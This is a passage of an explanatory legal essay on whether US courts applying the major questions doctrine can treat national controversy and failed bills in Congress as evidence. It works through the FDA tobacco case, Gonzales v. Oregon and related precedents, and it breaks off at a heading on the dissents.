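# Political controversy and failed legislation as evidence that a question is major

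## What the major questions doctrine is and how controversy enters it

The major questions doctrine is a rule that United States courts use to interpret statutes. It applies when a government agency or the President claims that an act of Congress authorizes an action of exceptional economic or political significance. The government must then point to clear congressional authorization, and broad wording is not enough. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has relied on the doctrine, at least in part, to stop a moratorium on evictions, a workplace vaccine rule, a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. In February 2026 three Justices relied on it in ruling against President Trump's tariffs.

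Before applying the doctrine, a court has to decide that the action is significant enough to trigger it, a property that lawyers call "majorness". Two kinds of evidence for majorness are odd for a court to use: that people are arguing about the action, and that Congress has failed to pass bills that would have done something similar.

### How Congress hands over power

An agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has only the powers that Congress grants it by statute. These grants, called delegations, are often worded broadly. Chief Justice John Roberts gathered some examples in the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. One statute charges the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with ensuring "safe and healthful working conditions", another has the EPA determine the "best system of emission reduction", and a third lets the Secretary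 of Education "waive or modify" the rules of federal student aid. Congress uses broad wording because, as Justice Elena Kagan has argued, its members often know too little about a subject to regulate it in detail and cannot easily foresee how circumstances will change.

Someone who opposes an agency's action eventually sues, arguing that the statute doesn't authorize it. In an ordinary case, the court looks for the best reading of the statute, and the government wins if its reading is the best one. In the tariff case, Kagan described the method as reading the provision's language, looking at its place in the wider statute, and applying a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress typically delegates.

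For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, named for a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The major questions doctrine began as a limit on that deference. Levin (2024), in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, begins its history with *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), in which the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco. The Court treated the question's importance as one of several reasons to conclude that Congress had already answered it. Levin objects that later opinions cite the early cases as if they had established the much stronger rule that courts apply now. That rule remains in force even though the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

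### The two steps

Courts applying that rule first ask whether the action raises a major question. If it does, the government loses unless Congress clearly authorized the action. If it does not, the courts interpret the statute in the ordinary way.

OSHA's statute illustrates the difference. If the agency required hard hats on building sites, nobody would call that a major question, and the agency would need only a sensible reading of "safe and healthful working conditions". But when OSHA told large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, a rule covering 84 million people, the Court held in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) that the same words did not authorize the rule. Vaccination plausibly makes a workplace more healthful, and three dissenting Justices thought the statute covered it, but a plausible reading is not enough at the second step.

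The Justices disagree about how much better than plausible the government's reading must be. *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Robe, 2026) sets out the two main positions. On the strict view, held by Justice Neil Gorsuch, the government must show that its reading is clearly correct, so even the best reading can fail. On the milder view, held by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, importance is one clue to meaning among others, because reasonable readers expect lawmakers to grant important powers clearly. Barrett defends the doctrine as an ordinary way of reading words in context. Kagan rejects any special demand for clarity, and voted against the tariffs because she thought the government's reading failed even the normal test.

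Under the strict view, a statute must be clear but need not use particular words. Gorsuch wrote that the statute in the tariff case would have sufficed if it had contained "tariff", "duty", "tax on imported goods" or any similarly clear phrase. Instead it granted a power to "regulate" importation, and Gorsuch thought that word was broad enough to cover almost anything a government does.

If the strict view is right, a court that finds a question major at the first step may reject a reading of the statute it would otherwise have adopted. To decide whether a question is major, courts have looked at how much the agency's action costs, how many people it affects, whether the government has ever done anything like it before, and how far it lies from the agency's usual expertise.

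These signs can also matter in the second step, when a judge asks whether Congress clearly authorized the action. When Gorsuch considered that question for the tariffs, his clues included whether the President was claiming a new power under an old statute and whether the action matched the official's expertise. Novelty can therefore count against the government twice, as evidence that the question is major and as evidence that the authorization is unclear.

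### Controversy and failed bills

Controversy evidence is disagreement among the public, among the states or within Congress that a court cites to show that a question is major. Deacon and Litman (2023), in *The New Major Questions Doctrine*, count it among the new signs of majorness that the Court came to rely on in its 2021–22 term. Their leading example is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned coal and was the first case in which a majority used the phrase "major questions doctrine". Roberts found the EPA's claim to authority more suspect because the agency's basic scheme had been the subject of "an earnest and profound debate across the country". He was quoting *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a case about assisted suicide. Gorsuch, concurring, pointed to debates in Congress and in state legislatures.

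A failed bill is one that was introduced in Congress but did not become law, for any reason. A rejected bill is one that a chamber voted down. Most failed bills are not rejected, because they never receive a vote in either chamber. Courts often write that Congress "rejected" a proposal when it merely failed to become law.

### Three things the evidence might show

A court that cites a national controversy or a failed bill could be trying to prove any of three claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence supports some better than others.

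Suppose Congress passes a broadly worded environmental statute in 1970. In 2009, a bill that would expressly grant an agency some power over factories fails. In 2015, the agency claims that the 1970 statute already gave it that power, and there is an uproar.

The most modest claim is that the question is important. Public controversy is decent evidence of this, since people seldom fight hard over trifles. But the intensity of a controversy does not always match the size of a rule's effects. A rule that costs little and affects few people may divide the country on moral or party lines, while an expensive one may pass with little notice outside the industry that pays for it. A failed bill adds a little evidence, because at least one member thought the subject worth a law, but members introduce thousands of bills in every two-year Congress. Controversy in 2015 is also evidence of importance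 in 2015, and leaves open whether anyone in 1970 would have considered the question important.

The 2015 dispute is almost no evidence for the stronger claim that Congress withheld the power when it wrote the statute 45 years earlier. Proof of that claim would decide the case, because the Congress of 1970 enacted the law. The 2009 bill is only slightly better evidence. Its sponsors may have thought that the agency lacked the power, but they may equally have thought that it had the power and wanted to remove any doubt. Members who did not support the bill may have considered it unnecessary or objected to something else in it.

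The inference is stronger when Congress later passes laws that assume the agency lacks the power. Levin notes that this happened in the tobacco case. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no authority over tobacco, and Congress enacted milder measures, such as warning labels, in light of those assurances. In that situation, however, the enacted laws are the main evidence, and the failed bills are supporting evidence at best.

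A failed bill is weak evidence even that today's Congress opposes the action. A Congress that does not pass a bill authorizing an action may also be unable to pass one forbidding it, in which case its inaction does not show which outcome it prefers. A vote by one chamber to disapprove of the action is better evidence. But even if a court had excellent evidence that most members opposed the agency's action, it would still have to explain why their opinion matters.

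### Why opinion in Congress is not law

The difficulty comes from the constitutional procedure for making statutes. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass the same text (bicameralism) and then send it to the President, who can sign or veto it (presentment). Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Congress must follow the same procedure to repeal or narrow a statute, so a failed bill or a hostile speech does not change the law.

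If a court counts present opposition against an agency, opposition that never became law has much the same effect as an amendment. This is one of Deacon and Litman's main objections. They argue that political parties and movements can in effect amend a broad statute by stirring up controversy about what an agency does with it, whether or not they intend to. They add that this undermines the doctrine's stated purpose of sending policy disputes to legislatures. Opponents have less reason to seek a vote in both chambers if enough controversy can achieve the same result.

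The same procedure also supports one of the better arguments for the doctrine, which Gorsuch made in the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. In private life, he argued, a person can withdraw the authority of an agent who oversteps while acting on their behalf. Congress cannot do so as easily, because if a court mistakenly reads a large power into a statute, the President who enjoys that power can veto any bill that would take it back. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, replied that Congress is "not a helpless bystander", since either chamber can refuse to approve the money that an action needs.

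If Gorsuch has the stronger argument in this exchange, courts should be careful before finding large powers in vague words, but it doesn't follow that they should treat failed bills as a record of what Congress wants. If anything, his argument is a reason not to, because the harder it is for a majority to turn its wishes into law, the less a bill's failure reveals about those wishes.

The problem is sharper for textualists, who hold that a statute means what its words conveyed to readers when Congress enacted it. A reader in 1970 could not have consulted a bill from 2009. Lawyers call such a bill post-enactment legislative history, a term that covers what Congress or its members said or did, short of passing a law, after the statute was enacted. In the tariff case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson instead used committee reports that accompanied the 1977 statute and a 1941 amendment to its predecessor.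 Textualists distrust those reports too, because Congress never enacted them, but the reports at least came from the Congresses that passed the words in dispute. A textualist who cites a failed bill from decades later should use it only to show that the question is important, and must then explain how importance today bears on what the words meant when they were enacted.

### Two rationales

Whether such an explanation is available depends on the doctrine's purpose. In *West Virginia* the Court offered two rationales together, "separation of powers principles and a practical understanding of legislative intent", and Roberts repeated them in 2026.

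The rationale from intent rests on a guess that legislators tend to settle large questions themselves and leave the details to agencies, so they are unlikely to have granted an enormous power through a vague phrase. In the tobacco case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supported this by citing a 1986 article by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, saying that Congress is more likely to have focused on major questions and answered them. Levin replies that Breyer had nothing like the present doctrine in mind and that the Court's claims about intent rest largely on what it prefers to believe Congress would have wanted.

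The separation-of-powers rationale rests on the Constitution rather than on a guess about what Congress intended. The Constitution gives the legislative power to Congress, and a court that reads vague words generously lets the executive branch make law in Congress's place. Gorsuch, the rationale's main proponent, finds the same caution in much older law. In 1786, an English court considered a company of cutlers that had seized a member's badly made forks under its broad authority from Parliament to regulate its members. The judges held the seizure unlawful because taking a member's property was an "extraordinary power" that Parliament had not expressly granted.

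Levin objects that this rationale applies to minor questions as much as to major ones, because the Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power. Robe's history partly answers this objection. Under early agency law, which governed people who acted for others, a principal had to grant important powers expressly but could leave incidental ones to implication, so lawyers have evidently drawn some such line for a long time. But in the old cases that Gorsuch collects, a power was extraordinary because of what it allowed someone to do, such as seize property or borrow on another's credit, and none of the cases depended on whether the public was arguing about it.

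The rationale for the doctrine affects which evidence should count. If the doctrine is a guess about intent, courts should ask how important the question would have seemed to the Congress that wrote the statute. Later controversy is then relevant only if it reveals something those legislators would have recognized. If the doctrine protects the separation of powers, the question's importance today is itself relevant, because the concern is who gets to decide it now. Under either rationale, opposition in today's Congress is not enough by itself, because today's Congress is usually not the one whose intent matters, and it has not yet acted in the way the Constitution requires.

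### The six cases

The table covers the five cases named so far in which the Court discussed controversy, failed bills, or both, including *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) on student debt. It also includes the tariff case for comparison. The last two columns list what the Court's main opinion cited, excluding concurrences and dissents. In the tariff case, six Justices agreed on the result, but only three of them relied on the doctrine.

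| Case | Year | Action | Vote | Controversy evidence cited | Failed bills cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* | 2000 | FDA rules on tobacco | 5–4 | Tobacco's "unique political history" | Bills to give the FDA authority over tobacco |
| *Gonzales v. Oregon* | 2006 | Attorney General's rule against prescribing drugs for assisted suicide | 6–3 | "Earnest and profound debate" | Bills to grant the missing authority, mentioned as background |
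| *NFIB v. OSHA* | 2022 | Vaccination or testing at large employers | 6–3 | Senate vote disapproving of the rule | No particular bill; Congress had enacted nothing similar |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* | 2022 | Emissions rule shifting generation away from coal | 6–3 | "Earnest and profound debate", quoting *Gonzales* | Cap-and-trade bills and carbon tax proposals |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* | 2023 | Cancellation of student debt | 6–3 | Sharp debate over the plan | More than 80 student loan bills in a single Congress |
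| *Learning Resources v. Trump* | 2026 | Tariffs under an emergency statute | 6–3 | None | None |

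## Tobacco and the FDA: rejected bills as evidence of what a statute means

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule meant to keep cigarettes and smokeless tobacco away from children. It barred sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the photo ID of buyers younger than 27, banned vending machines in places that admit minors, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. The agency reported that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that 82 percent of adult smokers had smoked their first cigarette before turning 18.

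The FDA had never before claimed power over ordinary cigarettes. It now claimed that power under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which lets the agency regulate drugs and devices. The Act's definition of "drug" includes anything other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Because nicotine stimulates, calms, suppresses appetite and causes addiction, the FDA concluded that it is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it.

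The word "intended" was difficult because tobacco companies no longer advertised these effects. The FDA argued that the companies could foresee the effects, that people smoke to get them, and that company documents showed the companies had designed cigarettes to supply them. In 1972 an industry scientist had urged executives to think of the cigarette "as a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine".

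The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Brown & Williamson*. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that the FDA was right about what "intended" means, but held that Congress had denied the agency power over tobacco.

### A statute that did not fit

O'Connor's opening argument relies on enacted laws rather than failed bills. Under the 1938 Act, she reasoned, a drug or device may stay on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had documented at length that tobacco is unsafe, so if the Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had later passed several laws about cigarettes, each on the assumption that shops would go on selling them. O'Connor concluded that the Act did not cover tobacco.

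The FDA had tried to counter this reasoning by arguing that a ban would be more dangerous, because millions of addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and a black market would offer them something worse. O'Connor replied that the Act concerns whether a product is safe for the person who uses it, and that the dangers of banning it are a separate matter.

Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought that if the Act really requires the FDA to ban unsafe devices, O'Connor's argument shows that the FDA has jurisdiction over cigarettes and must ban them. He did not think the Act required a ban, because its section on banned devices says that the agency "may" start proceedings. This is a good reply if one looks only at the 1938 Act. O'Connor's answer depends on the later laws, which is why the history of tobacco legislation takes up so much of her opinion.

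### Eight failed bills and six enacted laws

O'Connor cited eight bills that would have given the FDA or its predecessor authority over tobacco, one from 1929 and seven from after the 1938 Act. She also cited six laws on smoking and health that Congress did enact, and a long series of statements by officials that the FDA lacked this authority. The table compares these for the years after 1938. Its last row comes from Breyer's dissent.

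| Years | What officials said about FDA authority | Bills that failed | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | The Surgeon General and the FDA's deputy commissioner denied it | Four, to bring smoking products under the 1938 Act | A warning on cigarette packs, with no other health statement to be required there (1965) |
| 1969–72 | The FDA commissioner said only Congress could label or ban cigarettes | None cited | A ban on broadcast advertising and a stronger warning (1969 Act) |
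| 1983–86 | A health department official said Congress had reserved the issue to itself | None cited | Regular reports on addiction (1983), new warnings (1984), similar rules for smokeless tobacco (1986) |
| 1987–92 | The FDA commissioner said regulation under the 1938 Act did not look possible | Three, to give the FDA jurisdiction | Federal grants conditioned on state bans on sales to minors (1992) |
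| 1995–97 | The FDA claimed it | At least four, to deny the FDA authority | A law that left the question open (1997) |

O'Connor wrote that Congress had "considered and rejected" the bills that would have granted the power, but she reported no vote against any of them. She said of the four bills from the 1960s only that none became law, so her opinion gives evidence that they failed but not that Congress rejected them.

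The 1929 bill is the only one that came before the 1938 Act, so it is the only one that could be evidence of the background against which Congress wrote the Act. It would have extended the 1906 food and drug law to tobacco, which suggests that at least its sponsor thought the 1906 law did not reach tobacco. But that law covered only recognized medicines and substances intended to treat or prevent disease. The 1938 Act added the words about affecting "the structure or any function of the body", which the FDA had asked for in order to reach products, such as slimming remedies, that did not claim to treat a disease. The 1929 bill is therefore poor evidence that the 1938 definition excluded tobacco.

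### How O'Connor combined them

O'Connor went through the bills one by one, but then wrote, "We do not rely on Congress' failure to act." She relied instead on ratification, the idea that Congress can adopt an existing reading of a statute by passing further laws premised on it. Congress knew the FDA had denied having authority over tobacco when it enacted its own warning requirements and advertising limits. On her account, Congress thereby accepted the FDA's view and made it part of the law.

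A few pages after the disclaimer, O'Connor turned to the importance of the question, which she said shaped the Court's inquiry "at least in some measure". She wrote that tobacco had its own political history, in the course of which Congress had "squarely rejected proposals to give the FDA jurisdiction over tobacco". She was referring to the failed bills again, this time in the part of the opinion that later courts treat as a foundation of the major questions doctrine.

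O'Connor used the rejected bills, along with the enacted laws, as evidence of "Congress' consistent judgment to deny the FDA this power", which is a claim about what the law provides. To show that tobacco was important, she relied instead on the industry's share of the American economy and the FDA's claim that it could ban cigarettes altogether. Under the *Chevron* framework that then applied, she held that Congress had directly addressed whether the FDA had jurisdiction and had decided that it did not. She did not demand especially clear authorization, and Justice Barrett later defended the decision as ordinary reading in context.

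The opinion's argument rests almost entirely on the six laws and would stand without the failed bills. At most, the bills add evidence that Congress had an alternative in front of it. The 1965 House committee hearings on cigarette labeling covered several bills, including Representative Udall's bill to apply the 1938 Act to smoking products. The FDA's deputy commissioner testified there that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco sold without drug claims. Because Congress passed the labeling law after those hearings, the law looks more like a choice and less like an oversight.

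### Breyer's dissent: the bills failed in both directions

Breyer answered that Congress, which had never granted the FDA authority over tobacco, had also never taken it away. After the FDA announced its plans in 1995, members introduced bills to forbid the agency to regulate tobacco, and those failed too. If the failure of bills granting authority shows that Congress wanted to keep the FDA out, the failure of these bills should show that Congress wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco. Breyer concluded only that neither side had been able to "muster the votes necessary" to change the law.

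He also cited an older case to argue that an agency's failed request for a power does not prove that the agency lacked it.

The majority had pointed to a pattern of Congress acting quickly to keep other agencies from regulating tobacco. In 1975 a court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had jurisdiction over cigarettes under a law on hazardous substances, and in 1976 Congress passed a statute removing that jurisdiction. Breyer thought this showed that Congress knew how to strip an agency of power over tobacco, yet it had not done so to the FDA in the more than three years since the agency's rule.

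In the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, Congress provided that nothing in the Act should affect the question of whether the FDA had authority over tobacco. Breyer noted that this was the only time Congress had expressly addressed the question in a statute, and that it had declined to answer it.

This part of the dissent seems right, and O'Connor half concedes it in her disclaimer. The symmetry is not perfect, since a member of Congress who did nothing in 1965 left tobacco outside FDA regulation, while one who did nothing in 1997 left the question to a pending lawsuit. But the difficulty of passing any bill easily explains both kinds of inaction, and neither is evidence of what the 1938 Act means.

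The harder disagreement is over the laws Congress did enact. Breyer read them as leaving the FDA's jurisdiction unchanged. The only provision that clearly conflicted with the FDA's powers was the ban on requiring any other health statement on cigarette packs, and nobody claimed that the FDA's rule violated it. He added that Congress had been thinking of a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which had proposed its own warnings in 1964. LSU's *Reading a case closely*, a law teacher's annotated version of the opinion, suggests another target by asking students which laws Congress was really aiming at and hinting at a later case about smokers' lawsuits. On either account, a clause aimed at something other than the FDA is weak support for excluding the agency from regulating tobacco altogether.

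Breyer also did not accept that the FDA's denials had been absolute. In 1963 and again in 1977, the agency had explained that cigarettes fell outside the definition because their makers made no health claims, so it could not prove intent. In the early 1990s it obtained the company documents, which allowed it to prove intent. O'Connor replied with statements that contained no such condition, including the 1983 testimony that Congress had reserved the regulation of tobacco to itself. The record contains both kinds of statement. O'Connor is more convincing on what a member of Congress would have taken away from the hearings, and Breyer is more convincing on the legal reasons the agency usually gave.

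Public controversy also came up in the case, but as an argument for the agency's authority, whereas now it is used as an argument against such authority. The FDA had received more than 700,000 comments on its proposal, the most in its history. Breyer argued that a decision this "important, conspicuous, and controversial" could not escape public scrutiny, and that voters could hold the President responsible for it. For him, controversy was a reason to worry less about letting an agency decide. O'Connor quoted the phrase and answered that an agency needs a grant of authority from Congress however controversial the issue is, but she did not say that controversy made the grant harder to find.

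### Baseball and trading stamps

The Supreme Court had drawn conclusions from failed bills long before the tobacco case. A well-known example is *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972). Curt Flood, an outfielder, had been traded to another club without his knowledge, and he sued under the antitrust laws after the league refused to let him make his own contract elsewhere. But the Court had ruled in 1922, and reaffirmed in 1953, that the antitrust laws do not apply to professional baseball. The original reason was that baseball was not interstate commerce. The Court no longer believed this by 1972, but it kept the exemption.

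Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion relied partly on what Congress had done since 1953. Members had introduced more than 50 bills about baseball and the antitrust laws, and none had ended baseball's exemption from them. The few that passed one chamber would have extended the exemption to other sports. *Flood v. Kuhn*, a summary from the Society for American Baseball Research, quotes Blackmun's description of this record as "positive inaction". He left it to Congress to remedy any illogic in the result.

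Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, pointed to other bills from the same decades. Congress had also declined to pass proposals to exempt professional sports in general, and the only exemption it had enacted for them concerned broadcasting rights. Douglas thought that if inaction was to be the guide, it favored applying the antitrust laws. Two Justices could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same record of failed legislation, depending on which bills they chose.

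The U.S. Supreme Court's *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) offers a somewhat better argument for treating failed proposals as evidence of what a statute means. To settle an antitrust suit, a trading stamp company had to offer shares to retailers who had used its service. One retailer sued for securities fraud, claiming that the company had made its prospects look worse than they were so that retailers would not buy. But since 1952 the lower courts had mostly held that only people who had bought or sold securities could bring such a suit. In the late 1950s the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to widen the statute to cover attempts to buy or sell, and Congress had not done so. The Court adopted the lower courts' rule, giving weight both to its long acceptance and to Congress's failure to change it.

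In both cases, inaction supported a reading that courts had already given, which is a more modest use than it may appear. People arrange their affairs around settled readings of statutes, and Congress can change those readings if it wishes, so courts have a separate reason to leave them alone. A judge can accept that reason and still think that the failed bills prove nothing about what the statute originally meant. In the tobacco case, no court had settled the question in this way. The longstanding reading was mainly the agency's, and the agency had abandoned it.

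### Scalia on silence

Justice Antonin Scalia made the best-known attack on this kind of reasoning in his dissent in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The case concerned a county agency that had considered sex in choosing whom to promote to road dispatcher. The majority upheld the promotion under a 1979 precedent on affirmative action. It remarked that Congress had not amended the statute in response, so the Supreme Court could assume that the precedent had read the statute correctly.

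Scalia objected first that the wishes of the present Congress are irrelevant, because a statute means what it meant when enacted. He added that considering one provision alone misrepresents even those wishes, because laws are packages of compromises. Suppose Congress requires hospitals to treat the poor and pays them a subsidy for it, and a court then wrongly holds that the statute contains no subsidy. Some legislators who voted for the package would never have voted for the subsidy alone. They now have the treatment requirement without the subsidy, so they have no reason to correct the court.

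And even if present wishes did matter, Scalia argued, silence would not reveal them. The Constitution makes legislation difficult on purpose, so a failure to act may mean any of five things:

1. Congress approves of the status quo.
2. It cannot agree on how to change it.
3. It does not know about it.
4. It does not care.
5. Its members are afraid to touch the subject.

Scalia illustrated the problem with two rulings on whether people can sue cities under a federal civil rights statute. In 1961 the Court held that they could not, and Congress did nothing. Seventeen years later the Court reversed itself, and Congress again did nothing. If congressional inaction shows that a ruling is correct, then both rulings were correct, even though they contradict each other. "Vindication by congressional inaction is a canard", Scalia wrote. Justice Gorsuch expressed a similar suspicion in his opinion for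 the Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

Breyer's tobacco dissent quotes another of Scalia's remarks, from 1990, that arguments from subsequent legislative history "should not be taken seriously, not even in a footnote". The quotation was pointed because Scalia had joined O'Connor's opinion. His vote is consistent with his principles only if the enacted laws decided the case and the failed bills played no part in the decision.

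### What an enacted law adds

Two of the explanations on Scalia's list do not fit the tobacco record. Congress was not ignorant, since officials told it repeatedly that the FDA lacked authority, and it was not indifferent, since it passed six laws in 27 years. But it may have been unable to agree on FDA regulation even though it could agree on warning labels, and some members who favored regulation may have settled for labels. Members may also have feared the tobacco industry and its voters. The six laws therefore do not establish that most members wanted the FDA kept out.

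The enacted laws make motive less important, because a statute binds whatever its supporters were thinking, even if some were merely timid. If Congress enacts a scheme that cannot operate alongside a broad reading of an older statute, a court has to reconcile the two, which it does not have to do with a bill that died in committee. The newer and more specific law will usually prevail.

A settled understanding strengthens the inference further, and Scalia's own point about compromises helps explain why. Members who voted for warning labels in 1984 had been told the year before that the health department had no authority to regulate tobacco. A member from a tobacco state might well have accepted stronger labels on that basis. If the FDA could later claim authority over tobacco under the 1938 Act, that member would have accepted them in exchange for a limit that turned out not to exist.

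O'Connor's conclusion is not certain, because it depends on how far the later laws conflict with FDA jurisdiction, and the conflict is uneven. It is strongest on labels, where the FDA would usually require warnings but Congress had forbidden additional ones, and on a ban, which Congress evidently did not want. It is weaker on vending machines and free samples, which the six laws did not forbid a federal agency to regulate. Sales to minors fall in between. The 1992 law left them to the states and used federal money to encourage states to act, but that is compatible with a federal rule.

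### Congress gives the FDA the power in 2009

In 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. The Act set up separate rules for tobacco instead of treating cigarettes as drugs or devices, and it forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or require that nicotine be reduced to zero.

After the Supreme Court held in March 2000 that the FDA had no power to regulate tobacco, the agency could get that power only from Congress. This would have been true even if Breyer's losing interpretation of the 1938 Act was correct, so the 2009 Act does not prove that the FDA had lacked the power all along.

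The terms of the new statute partly support each side. Its separate rules support O'Connor's view that the old Act was a bad fit for a product that is dangerous when used as intended and that Congress wanted to keep on sale. But its prohibition on a ban shows that regulating cigarettes without banning them, as the FDA attempted in 1996, was a coherent policy.

The Act is better evidence that Congress can respond when a court sends a large issue back to it. The law was more carefully designed than anything the FDA could have built from the 1938 definitions, though it came nine years after the ruling and nearly thirteen after the rule. Its passage also casts doubt on the phrase "consistent judgment", if that means a lasting preference. Bills to give the FDA this power failed in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, but a later one passed, so a court that used the earlier failures to predict what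 Congress would ultimately want would have been wrong.

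## Assisted suicide in Oregon: where "earnest and profound debate" comes from

In a single sentence of *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), Justice Anthony Kennedy treated public controversy as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted a power, which O'Connor had not done in the tobacco case six years earlier. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not forbid Oregon's doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients. Kennedy took the sentence's best-known words, "earnest and profound debate," from an earlier case about assisted suicide, where they had served a different purpose.

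### The phrase in 1997

Washington State made it a felony to help someone commit suicide. Four doctors, three gravely ill patients and a nonprofit organization sued, arguing that the Constitution's protection of liberty covers a dying adult's choice to commit suicide with a doctor's help. A federal appeals court agreed with them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997).

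Chief Justice William Rehnquist found no right to assistance in suicide in the nation's traditions, because English and American law had punished or disapproved of it for more than 700 years. He mentioned only in his last paragraph, after announcing the holding, that Americans were engaged in "an earnest and profound debate about the morality, legality, and practicality" of the practice. He added that the ruling "permits this debate to continue, as it should in a democratic society". O'Connor, concurring, saw no reason to think the democratic process would strike the wrong balance and noted that the states were already studying the question.

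Rehnquist was explaining why judges should stay out of the debate. If the Court had found a constitutional right to assisted suicide, it would have taken the question away from every legislature in the country. He was not interpreting a statute, and no agency was claiming a power.

### Oregon's law and the Attorney General's rule

Oregon voters approved the Death With Dignity Act in 1994, making Oregon the first state to legalize assisted suicide, and in 1997 they rejected a measure to repeal it. To qualify, a patient must have an incurable disease that doctors expect to cause death within six months. The attending doctor must check that the request is voluntary and informed, and a second doctor must confirm the diagnosis. The doctor may prescribe or dispense a lethal drug but may not administer it. In 2004, 37 patients ended their lives under the Act.

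Federal law was relevant because Oregon's doctors were prescribing drugs covered by the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse and their medical use. The doctors were prescribing Schedule II drugs, which patients can generally get only with a written prescription from a doctor registered with the Attorney General. A 1971 regulation also requires the doctor to issue the prescription for a "legitimate medical purpose". Since 1984 the Attorney General has also been able to refuse or revoke a doctor's registration as "inconsistent with the public interest", after considering five factors, including the state licensing board's advice and threats to "public health and safety".

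In 1997 Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Hyde asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to act against Oregon's doctors under this statute. The agency's director was willing at first, but Attorney General Janet Reno concluded in 1998 that the Act did not allow the agency to "displace the states as the primary regulators of the medical profession". Members of Congress then introduced bills in 1998 and 1999 to grant the power Reno thought was missing.

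Kennedy wrote only that this legislation "failed to pass". He reported it among the background facts and drew no inference from it, although O'Connor had relied heavily on a similar sequence in the tobacco case. His restraint was sensible, because he cited no vote against either bill, and without one their failure is poor evidence that Congress opposed them. In 1997 Congress had also enacted a law that barred the use of federal money to support assisted suicide. Kennedy did not mention that law, and it would not have helped him much, since a ban on funding is compatible with either view of what the 1970 Act allows.

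John Ashcroft, who as a senator had supported efforts to curtail assisted suicide, became Attorney General in 2001. That November, without consulting Oregon, he issued a rule declaring that assisting suicide is not a "legitimate medical purpose" and that prescribing controlled drugs for it violates the Controlled Substances Act, regardless of state law. Doctors who kept prescribing them risked losing their registration and possibly being prosecuted. Oregon sued, together with a doctor, a pharmacist and several terminally ill patients. The Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act* notes that Alberto Gonzales had replaced Ashcroft by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the case carries Gonzales's name.

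### What decided the case

The government argued that "legitimate medical purpose" is vague and that courts should defer to the Attorney General's reading of it. Kennedy agreed that the phrase is vague but denied that Congress had given the Attorney General the authority to settle what it means.

Kennedy relied mainly on the text. The Act authorizes the Attorney General to make rules only about "registration" and "control", and for the "efficient execution of his functions", whereas many statutes let an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out the whole act. The Act defines "control" as adding a drug to a schedule, which Ashcroft's rule did not do. The rule also did not apply the five factors for registration. It declared a whole class of medical conduct to be a crime. He thought it would be very odd for Congress to set such careful limits on removing a single doctor from the register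 and then grant this much larger power by implication.

When the Attorney General decides which schedule a drug belongs in, the Act requires him to accept the scientific and medical findings of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Kennedy concluded that Congress had not meant to leave medical judgments to an official without medical training. The Act also presupposes that the states regulate doctors, since it makes registration depend on a state license and displaces state law only where the two directly conflict. Kennedy found that Congress had set uniform standards of medical practice in connection with the Act in only one area, the treatment of narcotic addiction, where it had done so expressly and put the Secretary in charge.

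The sentence about the debate comes after most of this, on page 21 of a 28-page opinion. Kennedy wrote that the importance of assisted suicide "makes the oblique form of the claimed delegation all the more suspect", and added in a subordinate clause that the issue had been the subject of an "earnest and profound debate" across the country. He took "earnest and profound debate" from Rehnquist and paraphrased Rehnquist's "throughout the Nation" as "across the country". Later opinions on power plants and student loans quote Kennedy's combined wording.

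On a close reading, Kennedy finds the delegation suspect because the issue is important, and he cites the debate to show that importance. "All the more" also implies that the delegation was already suspect. He had opened the opinion by calling the lawsuit partly a product of the political and moral debate, but said that resolving the lawsuit required the familiar work of interpreting a statute.

The outcome would almost certainly have been the same without the debate. In the several pages after page 21, Kennedy considered whether Ashcroft's reading was persuasive on its own merits. He decided that it was not, because the Act is about addiction and recreational abuse, and his reasoning there did not return to the debate. He also wrote that it was "unnecessary even to consider" any rule requiring Congress to speak clearly, although courts now quote his phrase "earnest and profound debate" when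 they demand clear authorization.

Two hypothetical cases also suggest that the legal argument did not depend on the controversy. If Ashcroft had instead outlawed prescriptions for a treatment that nobody outside medicine had heard of, the limits on rulemaking, the role of the Secretary and the deference to state licensing would all have applied just as they did to assisted suicide. And if Congress had enacted the 1999 bill, Oregon would have lost its argument from the statute, even if the country had gone on arguing as fiercely as before. The controversy may still have made some Justices look harder at the statute than they otherwise would have.

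### The dissents

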